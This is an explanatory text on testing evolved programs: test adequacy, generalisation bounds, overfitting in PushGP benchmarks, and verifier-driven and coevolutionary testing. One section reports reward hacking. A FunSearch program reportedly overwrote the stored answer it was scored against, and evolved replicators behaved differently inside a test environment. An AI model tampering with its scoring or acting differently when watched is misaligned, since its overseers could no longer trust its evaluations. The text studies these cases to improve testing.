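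The whole program still needs testing, even when its parts have good tests. Two routines can each pass their own tests and still use the shared record inconsistently, for example if one numbers the seats from 0 and the other from 1. The risk of a fault also grows with the number of routines. If each of five routines has a 95% chance of being correct on every input it will receive, and their faults are independent, the chance that all five are correct is only about 77%.

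## What a finite set of tests can establish

People usually know only that an evolved routine passed some tests, not how likely it is to be correct on every input. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, and a large random sample of tests can establish an upper limit on how often the program fails. Tests can prove a program right only if they cover every input it could receive.

### Programs that agree on every test

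Suppose somebody wants a function that takes a year and returns the number of days in February. They supply four examples: 28 for 2023, 29 for 2024, 28 for 2025 and 29 for 2028. The full rule is that February has 29 days if the year is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. All five programs below pass the four examples, but they disagree on other years.

| Program | 2032 | 2100 | 2000 |
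|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 29 | 28 | 29 |
| 29 if the year is divisible by 4 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 29 if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| 29 if its last digit is 4 or 8 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| A table of the four examples, and 0 for any other year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding these three years to the examples would rule out every program here except the first, but a table with seven entries would then pass too. The original four examples leave 196 of the 200 years from 1901 to 2100 untested, and there are about 10^59 ways to assign 28 or 29 days to February in those years.

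A lookup table can fit any set of examples that don't contradict each other. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, argues that such a program hasn't learned anything, because its explanation of the data is as long as the data. Evolved programs can become more like lookup tables, as Vistrup's system did when it wrote a separate list-reversing rule for each length of list.

Testing every input would show whether a program is correct, but this is rarely possible. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2^54 possible multiplications, each taking some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded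 that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...", and that a convincing case for correctness has to take a program's internal structure into account.

The remark is a slight exaggeration. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, testing proves a function correct if it has a finite set of inputs and the tests cover them all. The tests for Koza's parity problems and Langdon's six-input logic problem covered every input. Even Smallest has only about 1.6 billion possible inputs if its four integers stay between −100 and 100, so a computer could check one finished program on all of them. It couldn't check every program in a GP run this way, and most functions that handle text or lists have far too many inputs to test them all.

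### Testing as program inference

Genetic programming infers a program from examples, and a tester looks for examples that would expose a wrong program. In 1983 Elaine Weyuker, a software-testing researcher, used this connection to define when tests are adequate. Tests are adequate for a program if somebody could infer its behaviour from the test inputs and outputs alone. If the inferred program also matches the specification, the tests are adequate for the specification too. The four February examples fail this standard because they fit at least five different rules.

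Fraser and Walkinshaw's *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* shows that tests can run every line of a program and still miss a fault. Its example program computes a person's body mass index and returns one of five categories, but mistakenly ends "normal" at 21 instead of 25. Five tests, one for each category, run every branch and every path through the code, and the program passes them all. Yet a person who is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms has an index of about 23, which the program wrongly classes as overweight. The five tests don't provide enough information to work out the thresholds between categories.

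Fraser and Walkinshaw relaxed Weyuker's idea by requiring only an approximate model instead of an exact one. Their method infers a model from one set of tests and checks the model's predictions on a second set. If the model is seldom wrong, the first set has captured most of the program's behaviour.

Whether a set of tests is adequate also depends on which other programs the tester considers possible. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, describe two notions of correctness that Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin analysed in 1982. In the first, a correct version of the program or an executable specification is available, and the tests must reveal any difference from it. In the second, the correct program is unknown but belongs to a known set of alternatives, so the tests must distinguish the program from every alternative that behaves differently.

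Bergadano and Gunetti turned the second notion into a procedure for generating tests. The procedure starts with no tests and looks for an alternative that agrees with the program on all tests so far. It then finds an input on which the two programs differ, adds that input to the tests, and repeats until no alternative is left. If the program under test is "29 if the year is divisible by 4" and the alternatives are the other four in the table, two tests are enough. The year 2032 rules out the last-digit rule and the lookup table, and 2100 rules out the other two.

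For GP, the natural set of alternatives is every program that the building blocks can form, which is usually far too many to rule out one by one. There is also no general method for deciding whether two programs always behave alike, so Bergadano and Gunetti's system stops looking for an input on which two programs differ after a limited time.

Mutation testing uses a much smaller set, made up of variants of the program with one small change each. It relies on the assumptions that tests which detect each change alone will also detect combinations of changes, and that some combination would make the program correct. These assumptions are reasonable for a nearly finished program written by a competent programmer, but an evolved program that passes its tests in an unintended way may be many changes away from a correct one.

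### Deciding which outputs are correct

The test for 2100 is useful only if somebody notices that 29 is the wrong answer. Whatever makes that judgement is called the test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones the test oracle problem, and note that it has received much less attention than generating test inputs.

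Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general no oracle can be both, although a person's judgement is arguably correct by definition when the program is meant to do what that person wants.

Correct outputs are easy to get for the GP benchmarks because their creators already had correct solutions, which can label a million inputs automatically. People with a new task have no such program, or they wouldn't need GP. If they work out the answers by hand at one minute each, 200 training cases and 2,000 held-out cases take about 37 hours. The Smallest problem would take less time, but Word Stats would take much longer because each case is a whole file.

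Hand-made answers can also be wrong. Someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will give 2100 29 days in February, and the search will then reject the full leap-year rule and keep the simpler one. Held-out cases from the same person won't reveal the mistake. The calculations below therefore put a limit on how often a program disagrees with its oracle, the source of the expected answers, which equals its error rate only if the oracle is right.

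### Passing cases the search has never used

A program that fails on a share *p* of inputs passes *n* independent random cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 0.15%, the chance of passing 2,000 cases is about 5%, and with a higher rate it is lower. An experimenter who sees a program pass all 2,000 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 0.15%, or one in 670.

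Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives the general formula. If a program makes no errors on *n* held-out cases, its failure rate is at most ln(1/δ)/*n*, where δ is the accepted chance that this limit is wrong. With δ = 0.05 this is about 3/*n*, so the 1,000 held-out cases for Smallest give a limit of 0.3%. The limit doesn't depend on the program's size or the method that produced it.

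The calculation holds only if the cases are independent random draws from the same source as the inputs the program will receive in use, and if the experimenter chooses the program before seeing its results on those cases. A user who runs GP 100 times and keeps whichever program passes its held-out cases breaks the second condition, because each of the 100 programs had a chance to pass by luck. Dividing δ by 100 corrects for this and raises the limit for 2,000 cases from 0.15% to 0.38%.

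A limit of 0.15% is good for a benchmark but too high for much real software. A program within that limit that runs a million times a day could fail 1,500 times. The problem is worse for software with many parts. If a job uses 100 routines that each fail independently on 0.15% of inputs, about 14% of jobs go wrong.

The upper limit that error-free tests place on a program's failure rate falls only in proportion to the number of tests. Showing that a program fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million error-free tests, and showing that it fails less than once in a billion takes about three billion. At one test per second, three billion tests would take about 95 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software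 needs, because it would take far too many tests.

### Passing cases the search has used

Passing the training cases is much weaker evidence, because the search selected the program for passing them. A program that fails on 10% of inputs has about one chance in 1.4 billion of passing 200 random cases. But 100 instructions can form 10^20 programs of length ten. If all of them failed at that rate, about 70 billion would still pass, and a search for passing programs might find one of those.

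Kanade's proof of the standard guarantee works the same way. Let *H* be the set of possible programs and |*H*| their number. Any one program with a failure rate of ε or more passes *n* random cases with probability at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which is no more than e^(−ε*n*). The chance that at least one such program in *H* passes is at most |*H*| times that. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

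ε = ln(|*H*|/δ)/*n*

With probability at least 1 − δ, every program in *H* that passes all *n* cases has a failure rate below ε. The table uses 100 instructions and δ = 0.05.

| Program length | Limit on the failure rate with 200 cases | Cases needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 25% | 4,900 |
| 20 | 48% | 9,500 |
| 50 | none (the formula gives 117%) | 23,300 |

The formula rounds slightly in the cautious direction. Without that rounding, the limit for length 50 is 69%, which is hardly more useful.

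Each additional instruction requires about 460 more test cases to keep the limit at 1%. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this steady increase with the computation needed to try every candidate program, which grows exponentially with program length. For large programs, someone still has to supply the correct answers for thousands of cases.

Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, derive a similar guarantee for evolved formulas, which usually fit their data only approximately. The guarantee is an upper limit on the gap between a formula's error on the training data and its expected error on new data. One part of the limit depends on the number of possible tree structures, and another on how strongly the output reacts to changes in the formula's adjustable constants. Both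 parts shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving either one takes four times as much data.

This analysis supports the common practice of limiting program size. The logarithm of the number of possible trees grows roughly in proportion to the size limit, so halving the limit nearly halves the logarithm. A depth limit has less effect by itself. With ten operations and five kinds of leaf, restricting trees to a depth of eight lowers the logarithm per node by only about 2%, although it also caps the size of each tree.

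### Why the guarantee is usually too pessimistic

The proof adds up every bad program's chance of passing as if no two ever passed the same cases, but real programs often do. Langdon's one-bit machine, for example, has about a million programs of length ten, but they compute only four different functions. Counting functions instead of programs lowers the limit for 200 cases from 8.4% to 2.2%. Nobody knows how many different functions a typical set of Push instructions can compute, so this correction can seldom be made.

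A GP run also examines far fewer programs than exist. If a computer chose 1.2 million programs at random without using the training cases, |*H*| would be 1.2 million and the limit for 200 cases would be 8.5%, whatever the programs' length. That figure doesn't directly apply to evolution, because results on the same cases determined which programs the run tried next.

Langford constructs learning tasks on which the guarantee is almost exact, which proves that it can't be improved much without more information about the problem. On ordinary tasks, the true failure rate may be well below the limit, and could be zero even when the limit is 25%. Held-out cases are a much better way to measure the true rate.

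### How a preference for short programs helps

Treating all programs alike is wasteful if some are much shorter than others. Langford's more general version divides δ among the programs before anyone sees the training cases and gives shorter programs larger shares. Each program's limit then depends on its own share instead of the total number of programs.

With 100 instructions to choose from, even PushGP's lowest size limit in the 2015 benchmark, 200 instructions, would require about 92,400 cases to hold the failure rate to 1%, if every program counted equally. Singhal and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a search that tries the shortest programs first and returns the first one that fits. If a correct program of length *L* exists, the limit is

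ε = [*L* ln *k* + ln(2*L*²/δ)]/*n*

where *k* is the number of instructions. For a correct program of length ten, 5,400 cases are enough. That is only about 500 more than if the user had known the length in advance.

Langford's guarantee can be used with evolution, even though evolution doesn't search in order of length. The guarantee holds for all programs at once, so the user can shorten a program after the run and use the limit for the shorter version. If a 300-instruction program shrinks to ten instructions and still passes every training case, the ten-instruction limit applies to it. Bloat therefore weakens the guarantee only if nobody removes it. The user must fix the instructions and the way of measuring length beforehand. Otherwise, someone could add an instruction that contains the whole lookup table and call the result short.

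A short program can still be wrong. "Divisible by 4" is shorter than the full leap-year rule, so a selection method that favors short programs would choose it until an example contradicted it. If the inputs are random years from 1900 to 2099, the shorter rule fails only on 1900, which is 0.5% of the years. It would pass all of 100 random cases about 61% of the time.

### What a low failure rate leaves out

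If the random years start at 1901 instead, the simpler rule passes every test, however many are run. A failure rate applies only to the source the inputs were drawn from, and kinds of input that are rare in that source barely affect it, however important they are. An input that occurs once in 10,000 cases has an 82% chance of not appearing in 2,000 tests. Dijkstra pointed out that testing a sample of the multiplier's inputs could miss whole classes of "critical" multiplications.

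Hand-picked edge cases help with this. In the second benchmark suite, as Hernandez and colleagues describe, the training set contains the edge cases and is filled out with random ones, while all 2,000 held-out cases are random. Including the edge cases makes sense for the search, but it means the training cases aren't a random sample, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them. The held-out cases also do little to test edge cases, so a program that handles the listed ones by special rules and gets similar ones wrong could still count as a success.

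Internal state makes the set of inputs much larger. Barr and colleagues count anything that can affect a program's behaviour as part of the input to a test, including the contents of a database and the state of a device. There are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 calls to the seat-booking component's three routines, not counting the choice of seats. If a fault appears only after the thousandth reservation, no test with 20 calls will find it. A long sequence counts as one case in the formulas because its calls aren't independent.

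Testers can't control all the conditions a program runs under. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* notes that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions such as what other programs on the same computer are doing.

Tests also do not check requirements that nobody wrote into them. GP benchmarks usually compare only outputs, although running time, power consumption and changes to stored data may matter just as much to the user. Larger test suites have gaps too. The hidden tests in *SpecFirst* do not cover some of the original programs' code, so a rebuilt program could omit what that code does without losing points.

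Security is especially hard to test because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a login routine accepts the correct password and also one particular string of 20 random letters. It would almost certainly pass billions of tests on random inputs, but anyone who knew the string could log in to every account.

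## How often evolved programs pass the tests and are still wrong

On the 2015 benchmark, 35% of the programs that PushGP evolved to a perfect training score failed at least one held-out case. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) report this result in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* for 899 programs covering 24 problems. The sample included every program from the original lexicase runs that had passed all its training cases, plus a few later programs for Checksum.

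The share varied greatly between problems. The table shows how many of the 100 runs on each problem reached a perfect training score and how many succeeded by the benchmark's full rule. In Digits, a program must print the digits of a number on separate lines. In Super Anagrams, it must decide whether one word contains all the letters of another.

| Problem | Passed all training cases | Also passed all held-out cases |
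|---|---|---|
| Number IO | 100 | 98 |
| Smallest | 100 | 81 |
| Vector Average | 23 | 16 |
| Digits | 24 | 7 |
| Small or Large | 33 | 5 |
| Super Anagrams | 14 | 0 |

Easy problems raise the overall figure because they contribute the most programs. Without Number IO and Smallest, it would be about 58%. Even on Smallest, 19 of the 100 programs failed a held-out case.

### Deleting code that the tests don't need

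Most of the 899 programs contained code that made no difference to their training results. Helmuth and colleagues removed it with a simple procedure:

1. Run the program on every training case and record its errors.
2. Delete one or a few randomly chosen pieces of the program.
3. Run the shortened program on the same cases. If every error is the same as before, keep the shorter version. Otherwise, put the deleted pieces back.
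4. Return to step 2, for 10,000 attempts in all.

This took about as much computing as ten generations of a run with 1,000 programs and typically cut programs to half their size or less.

Randomly deleting parts of a program can turn a wrong program into a right one, because the deletions only have to preserve the results on the training cases. Suppose a program for Smallest is correct except for a surplus rule that returns *a* whenever *a* is 57. If no training case has 57 as its first number, random deletion can remove the rule without changing any training result, which makes the program correct. Algebraic simplification, such as replacing *x* + 0 with *x*, can't correct a program because it doesn't change the output on any input.

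The same freedom can make a correct program wrong. If the four February examples were the only training cases, the procedure could cut the full leap-year rule down to "divisible by 4".

In practice the harm was rare. Helmuth and colleagues tried five versions of the procedure and applied each one 100 times to every program, which produced about 450,000 simplified programs:

| Original program | Simplified versions | Passed all held-out cases | Failed at least one |
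|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a held-out case | 156,404 | 53,787 (34%) | 102,617 (66%) |
| Passed all held-out cases | 293,000 | 289,265 (99%) | 3,735 (1%) |

Overall, the share of programs that generalised rose from 65% to 76% after simplification. The rows count simplified versions, not separate programs, because random deletions can reduce the same program to different final versions. For example, one of the six programs for Double Letters generalised before simplification, but only 37 of its 100 simplified versions still did under one version of the procedure. Simplification did not harm the other five programs.

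The five versions differed in what they could delete and whether they could later restore it. Some could also replace an instruction with one that does nothing, which helps when a program needs something in that position but doesn't depend on what it is. All five significantly improved generalisation, with no significant difference between them, but nearly a quarter of the simplified programs were still wrong. Helmuth and colleagues recommend that PushGP users always simplify the result of a run, which seems right for anyone who can't check it on new cases.

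### Why shorter programs did better

Most of the corrected programs were small. A failing program was much more likely to become correct if it shrank to fewer than about 25 elements, and most that remained large were still wrong. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that the large programs contain many ad hoc pieces, each fitted to a few training cases, instead of a general method. The procedure can't delete such a piece, because the program would then fail those cases.

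That explanation is plausible, but the pattern could also arise because problems that need long programs are harder to get right. The five problems with the worst generalisation were among those with the largest simplified programs. It would be fairer to compare short and long programs for the same task.

*Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) reports how often programs that passed every training case also generalised. Rosin's system, which isn't GP, makes small random changes to a single program of up to 32 instructions in a simplified assembly language. Once a program passes every training case, the score adds a point for each instruction that does nothing, so the search continues towards simpler programs that still pass. Averaged over 18 solved tasks, 79.9% of all the programs with perfect training results generalised, compared with 84.3% of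 the final, simplified programs from each run. The final programs did better on all but one task.

When Rosin kept only the runs that reached the smallest size found for their task, every program generalised. This 100% result is weaker evidence than it seems, because for each of three tasks, including sorting a list quickly, only one run produced a correct program. Still, the comparison holds the task fixed, and its result is in the same direction as the PushGP data.

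Rosin also observed how the ad hoc pieces build up in the Collatz Numbers task, where the program counts the terms of a number sequence. Ordinary hill climbing, which accepts any change that doesn't lower the score, kept adding rules that fixed a few training cases at a time. The result was a complicated program whose output stayed constant over one range of inputs and then jumped to another constant. Its training score rose slowly while its score on new inputs did not change, and none of 30 runs found a correct program.

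Rosin instead tried a long series of variants and accepted only the best. This skipped most of the small gains and favoured larger ones, such as a loop that repeatedly multiplies by 3, divides by 4 and counts its steps. That loop is wrong, but it has the right general form. From there, 60% of runs reached a correct program, and every program that passed the training cases also passed the held-out ones. Overfitting can therefore prevent the search from finding a correct program, as well as make it return a program that fails on held-out cases.

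### A different set of tasks

Yuan and Banzhaf report higher rates for the list-processing tasks on which they tested iterative improvement. They generated 100 new examples for each task and checked every program that had passed the original 100:

| Method | Tasks solved on the training examples | Also right on 100 new examples | Share | Average size in nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 24 | 23 | 96% | 12.8 |
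| Iterative improvement, extending patches | 141 | 133 | 94% | 12.1 |
| Iterative improvement, evolving patches | 136 | 122 | 90% | 12.3 |
| Standard GP | 65 | 57 | 88% | 16.3 |
| Hill climbing with restarts | 80 | 68 | 85% | 10.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 62 | 51 | 82% | 22.5 |

These figures don't show that the methods are safer than PushGP. Yuan and Banzhaf derived each task from a short random program, so a short solution always existed in the language the search was using, which isn't guaranteed for a textbook task. Their check was also easier to pass. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing their 100 new examples, but only about one chance in 23,000 of passing the 1,000 held-out cases for Smallest.

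Comparisons within the table also need care, because each method solved a different set of tasks. The sampling method's 96% comes from 24 tasks that were probably the easiest. Standard GP and the patch-extending method each produced eight programs that failed on new examples, but the patch-extending method had solved more than twice as many tasks. Program length doesn't fully explain the ranking. Simulated annealing produced the longest programs and had the worst rate, but hill climbing, which produced the shortest, had the second worst.

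### Lexicase selection and true-or-false answers

In the PushGP table, two of the worst results are for problems with very few possible outputs: Super Anagrams (true or false) and Small or Large ("small", "large" or nothing). In grammar-guided GP, too, lexicase selection overfits especially on problems like these.

This is partly because such answers carry little information. If the right output for 640 is "small", the example shows only that the cut-off is above 640. A program that puts the cut-off at 1,004 instead of 1,000 fails only on the few inputs in between.

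A wrong program can also pass tests by luck. A program that answers true or false at random has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one test and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. If each test had 100 equally likely answers, the chance of guessing all ten correctly would be 1 in 10^20.

Such luck helps a program more under lexicase selection. *A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 300 papers, notes that the method usually compares programs on only a few cases before choosing a parent, and that this can harm generalisation. If each case eliminated half of the remaining programs, ten cases would reduce a population of 1,000 to about one. A program could therefore become a parent because an arbitrary condition happens to give the right answer on a case that most other programs get wrong. When there are only two possible answers, such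 conditions are easy to find, and over many generations a program can accumulate enough of them to pass every training case. Consistent with this explanation, grammar-guided GP on a problem of this kind produced longer programs with more branches and loops under lexicase selection than under other selection methods.

Having few possible outputs doesn't always lead to overfitting. Mirror Image also has only two possible outputs, true and false, and PushGP solved it in all 100 runs of one experiment, probably because four instructions are enough. Most of the programs evolved for Digits still failed, even though that problem has a great many possible outputs. Overfitting is also not a good reason to return to tournament selection, since lexicase selection solved far more of the 2015 problems. If a method finds far more programs with perfect training scores, it is acceptable for some of them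 to be wrong, provided that someone checks them.

One remedy is to compare programs on small batches of cases. With batches of ten, a program survives a round only if no remaining program has a better average, so a special rule that fixes one case counts for much less. Sobania and Rothlauf (2022), in *Program Synthesis with Genetic Programming*, tried this on three benchmark problems. Success rates were similar to or better than those of ordinary lexicase selection, and generalisation often improved. The batches have to stay small, because comparing averages over every training case would be equivalent to comparing summed scores.

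The evidence on down-sampling is less clear. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which it reduced overfitting, but they cite later studies that attribute its success to letting a run evaluate more programs rather than to better generalisation.

Another option is to keep searching after the first perfect score and then choose the shortest passing program. Yuan and Banzhaf suggest this for their own method, and it has improved generalisation in grammar-guided GP.

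### Estimating generalisation without more answers

Adding training cases helps too, but somebody usually has to work out the correct outputs. Sobania and Rothlauf (2021), in *A generalizability measure for program synthesis with genetic programming*, proposed a way to estimate, without any new correct outputs, whether a program will generalise. The search continues after it finds a program that passes all the training cases, and collects many different programs that also pass them. The computer then runs these programs on extra random inputs and groups those that give identical outputs on every input. The larger the biggest group is relative to the rest, the more likely the programs are to generalise.

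Programs can be wrong in many different ways, but correct programs should all give the same outputs. If twenty programs with different code agree on hundreds of new inputs, a natural explanation is that they share a correct method. If their outputs all differ, most of the programs must be wrong. Sobania and Rothlauf report that this measure of agreement predicted generalisation accurately on several standard problems.

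But programs can also agree on a mistake. Suppose a search finds ten programs that pass the four February examples, and the extra inputs are the years 2032, 2100 and 2000:

| Programs | Rule | Output for 2032, 2100, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Divisible by 4 | 29, 29, 29 |
| 3 | The full leap-year rule | 29, 28, 29 |
| 1 | Last digit is 4 or 8 | 28, 28, 28 |

The largest group contains 60% of the programs, and all six are wrong about 2100. This is most likely to happen when a simple rule covers all the training cases and the true rule has a rare exception. Programs from a single run may also share ancestors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between programs from separate runs. The measure is more useful as a warning, because when the programs scatter into many small groups, the training cases don't determine what the program should do.

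### Programs that exploit the scoring

The programs described so far gave the right answers on the training cases and wrong ones elsewhere. A program can also pass every case, old or new, without doing the job at all. If the tests for a sorting routine check only that its output is in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list passes every test, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

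Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure but fails at the task it was meant to measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from evolutionary computation. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 cases from across machine learning.

In one of these cases, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which such circuits normally use for timing, to see what evolution would do without them. The score rewarded any output signal at all, then the right frequency, then steadiness, and the equipment measured each circuit for two thousandths of a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The tracks on the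 circuit board were acting as an aerial, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of producing its own wave. Those radio waves were steady enough over so short a measurement to earn a high score.

Dharna and colleagues retell a case from the earlier collection, in which Claus Wilke and colleagues were studying small programs that copy themselves. To block mutations that made a program copy itself faster, their system ran each mutant in a separate test environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. The surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received the test environment's particular inputs, and copied at full speed outside it. Nobody had designed this response. The mutants that passed the filter were the ones that happened to have it.

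A more recent example comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes variations of a program and the computer runs and scores them. The scoring code compared a program's output with a correct answer stored in memory. According to Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, the search produced a program that found the stored answer and changed it to something easier to match. Other programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimals, or lists of identical values that the scoring code handled badly.

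More test cases of the same kind would not have exposed any of these faults. The empty-list routine would pass on a million more lists, and the radio would probably have scored just as highly on more two-millisecond measurements in the same laboratory. Held-out cases don't help either if the same code scores them. An experimenter who tested the empty-list routine on 2,000 held-out lists would see it pass every one and wrongly record that it generalises perfectly.

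The fix depends on whether the score rewards the wrong thing or the environment lets a program get around the task. Dharna and colleagues draw this distinction, though they add that the boundary is fuzzy. The sorting tests need a better score, such as one that also checks whether the output contains the same numbers as the input. FunSearch needed a barrier between the evolved code and the stored answer. In both cases somebody has to notice the problem first, usually by looking at what the program does instead of its score.

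Nobody can tell from these collections how common such programs are, because researchers contributed them for being surprising. The PushGP failures are probably almost all ordinary overfitting. PushGP's benchmark tests compare each output with a known right answer, and a Push program can't reach the scoring code because it works only with its own stacks. A program has more to exploit when it can use files, memory or a network, or when the tests check some property of the output because the right answer is unknown.

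The remedies for overfitting can make this problem worse. A routine that returns an empty list is shorter than one that sorts, so simplification would keep it, and selecting the shortest passing program would favour it over a correct one. If a search found twenty versions of it, they would all give the same output on every new input, so they would be predicted to generalise by Sobania and Rothlauf's measure.

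## Checks that go beyond a fixed list of examples

A GP user can check programs against more than a fixed list of examples. A verifier can search for inputs that make a promising program fail, the tests can evolve alongside the programs, or the user can state how the outputs for related inputs should compare. Each approach needs different help from the user. With ordinary GP, none has produced programs much larger than the benchmark solutions.

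### Letting a verifier choose the next test

A verifier takes a program and a specification and tries to prove that the program meets the specification on every allowed input. If the program doesn't, the verifier can often return a counterexample, which is an input on which it fails. In 2017 Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan used this to let GP collect its own tests, in a method they called counterexample-driven GP:

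1. Score the programs on the tests collected so far, and breed new ones as usual.
2. Give any program that does well on those tests to the verifier.
3. If the verifier proves the program correct, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the tests and return to step 1.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two integers, *a* and *b*. The specification has three requirements: the result is at least *a*, it is at least *b*, and it equals one of them. Starting with no tests, a search might go like this:

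| Program that passes all tests so far | Verifier's result | New test |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | Fails: returns 0 for 0 and 1 | 0, 1 |
| `b` | Fails: returns 0 for 1 and 0 | 1, 0 |
| `a + b` | Fails: returns 2 for 1 and 1 | 1, 1 |
| `if a > b then a else b` | Proved correct | none |

The last proof has two cases. If *a* is greater than *b*, the program returns *a*, which meets all three requirements. Otherwise it returns *b*, which must be at least as large as *a*, so it meets them too.

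Three tests were enough to guide this search, but they wouldn't have shown that the final program was right. The verifier is needed to rule out programs such as "if *a* = *b* then *a*, else *a* + *b*", which also passes all three tests but returns 5 for the inputs 2 and 3.

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, describe a similar system. It turns each program into a logical formula and asks a solver, Microsoft's Z3, for a valid input that leads to a wrong output. In one run the task was to average two whole numbers, rounding down, without ever producing a sum too large for the computer to store. The search went through these three programs:

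| Program | Verifier's result |
|---|---|
| Add X and Y, then halve the sum | Fails on large inputs, because the sum overflows |
| Halve X, halve Y, then add the halves | Fails if both are odd: 3 and 5 give 3 instead of 4 |
| Add (X AND Y) to half of (X XOR Y) | Proved correct |

AND keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and XOR keeps those that are 1 in only one of them. For 3 and 5, which are 011 and 101 in binary, AND gives 1 and XOR gives 6, so the third program adds 1 to half of 6 and gets 4. According to Katz and Peled, the solver can easily check such programs even for 128-bit numbers. Numbers of that size form about 10^77 possible pairs, too many to test them all.

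A yes-or-no proof result would be a poor fitness score because a nearly finished program would score the same as a useless one. Katz and Peled therefore used three levels for each requirement, based on whether the program met it on none, some, or all valid inputs. They also scored programs on the counterexamples from earlier candidates, which gave finer differences in score and took less time than calling the solver.

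The averaging program has only four instructions and no loop. The solver-based system excluded loops because a program without them always finishes and is easy to turn into a formula. To prove that a loop works for any number of repetitions, a verifier usually needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. A person or a tool has to find that invariant as well as the program.

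Katz and Peled had more success with state than most GP researchers. They worked on the mutual exclusion problem, in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time, and each needs code to run before and after using it. A list of tests is a weak check on this code because a fault may appear only when the processes' steps happen in one particular order. Katz and Peled instead scored the programs with a model checker, which examines every possible order. Starting from 150 random programs, the search found a solution with about seven lines of evolved code, similar to Dekker's classic algorithm. Later runs with extra operators found shorter solutions that Katz and Peled suggest may be simpler than Peterson's well-known algorithm.

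The user had to write a careful specification for this. If the only requirement were that the processes never use the resource at the same time, a program that never lets either of them use it would be provably correct. So the specification also required that a process waiting for the resource eventually gets it. The proof covers exactly two processes. No general method can prove such properties for an arbitrary number of processes, so for problems of that kind Katz and Peled checked particular sizes, kept the sizes that had exposed a fault, and accepted programs that passed enough checks, which is strong testing but not a proof.

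Other researchers have changed how this loop proposes or checks programs. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) uses GP and two non-evolutionary searches to propose the next candidate. A 2020 variant, cited in the survey by Sobania and colleagues, needs no formal specification. It draws failing cases from a longer list of labelled examples, so its final check can miss errors on inputs outside that list.

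Verifying candidates during the search can matter more than verifying them at the end. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) evolved controllers for docking a spacecraft, each paired with a certificate, a mathematical function that can be used to prove how the controller behaves. Every run produced new certified designs when the search reserved places for candidates with valid certificates, and no run did without that rule. Looking for certificates afterwards worked for only 2 of the 9,399 controllers from the unverified search. This suggests that selecting for performance alone can lead to designs that are hard to prove anything about, though the result may not carry over to programs, because the search adjusted numbers in a fixed formula and didn't write code.

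### Evolving the tests alongside the programs

A fixed set of tests can have a pattern that nobody intended. Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, gives the example of a program that should classify triangles by the lengths of their sides. The right answer is 0 for sides that can't form a triangle, 1 if all three differ, 2 if two are equal and 3 if all are equal. The four tests are (5, −2, 3), (4, 3, 6), (9, 9, 16) and (3, 3, 3), with answers 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program `a + b - c` passes all four, but for (5, 5, 5) it returns 5 instead of 3.

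*Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification* (Arcuri and Yao, 2007) proposed a way to find such inputs automatically. The system has one population of programs and another of tests. Programs gain fitness by passing tests, and tests gain fitness by making programs fail. As the programs improve, easy tests lose fitness and harder ones replace them.

A formal specification can be used to check whether an output is right without containing the correct answer. If a sorting program returns 1, 4, 2, 3, the specification can reject the result because 4 comes before 2. Arcuri's version also requires the output to contain the same values as the input, each the same number of times, so the routine from the previous section that always returns an empty list would fail.

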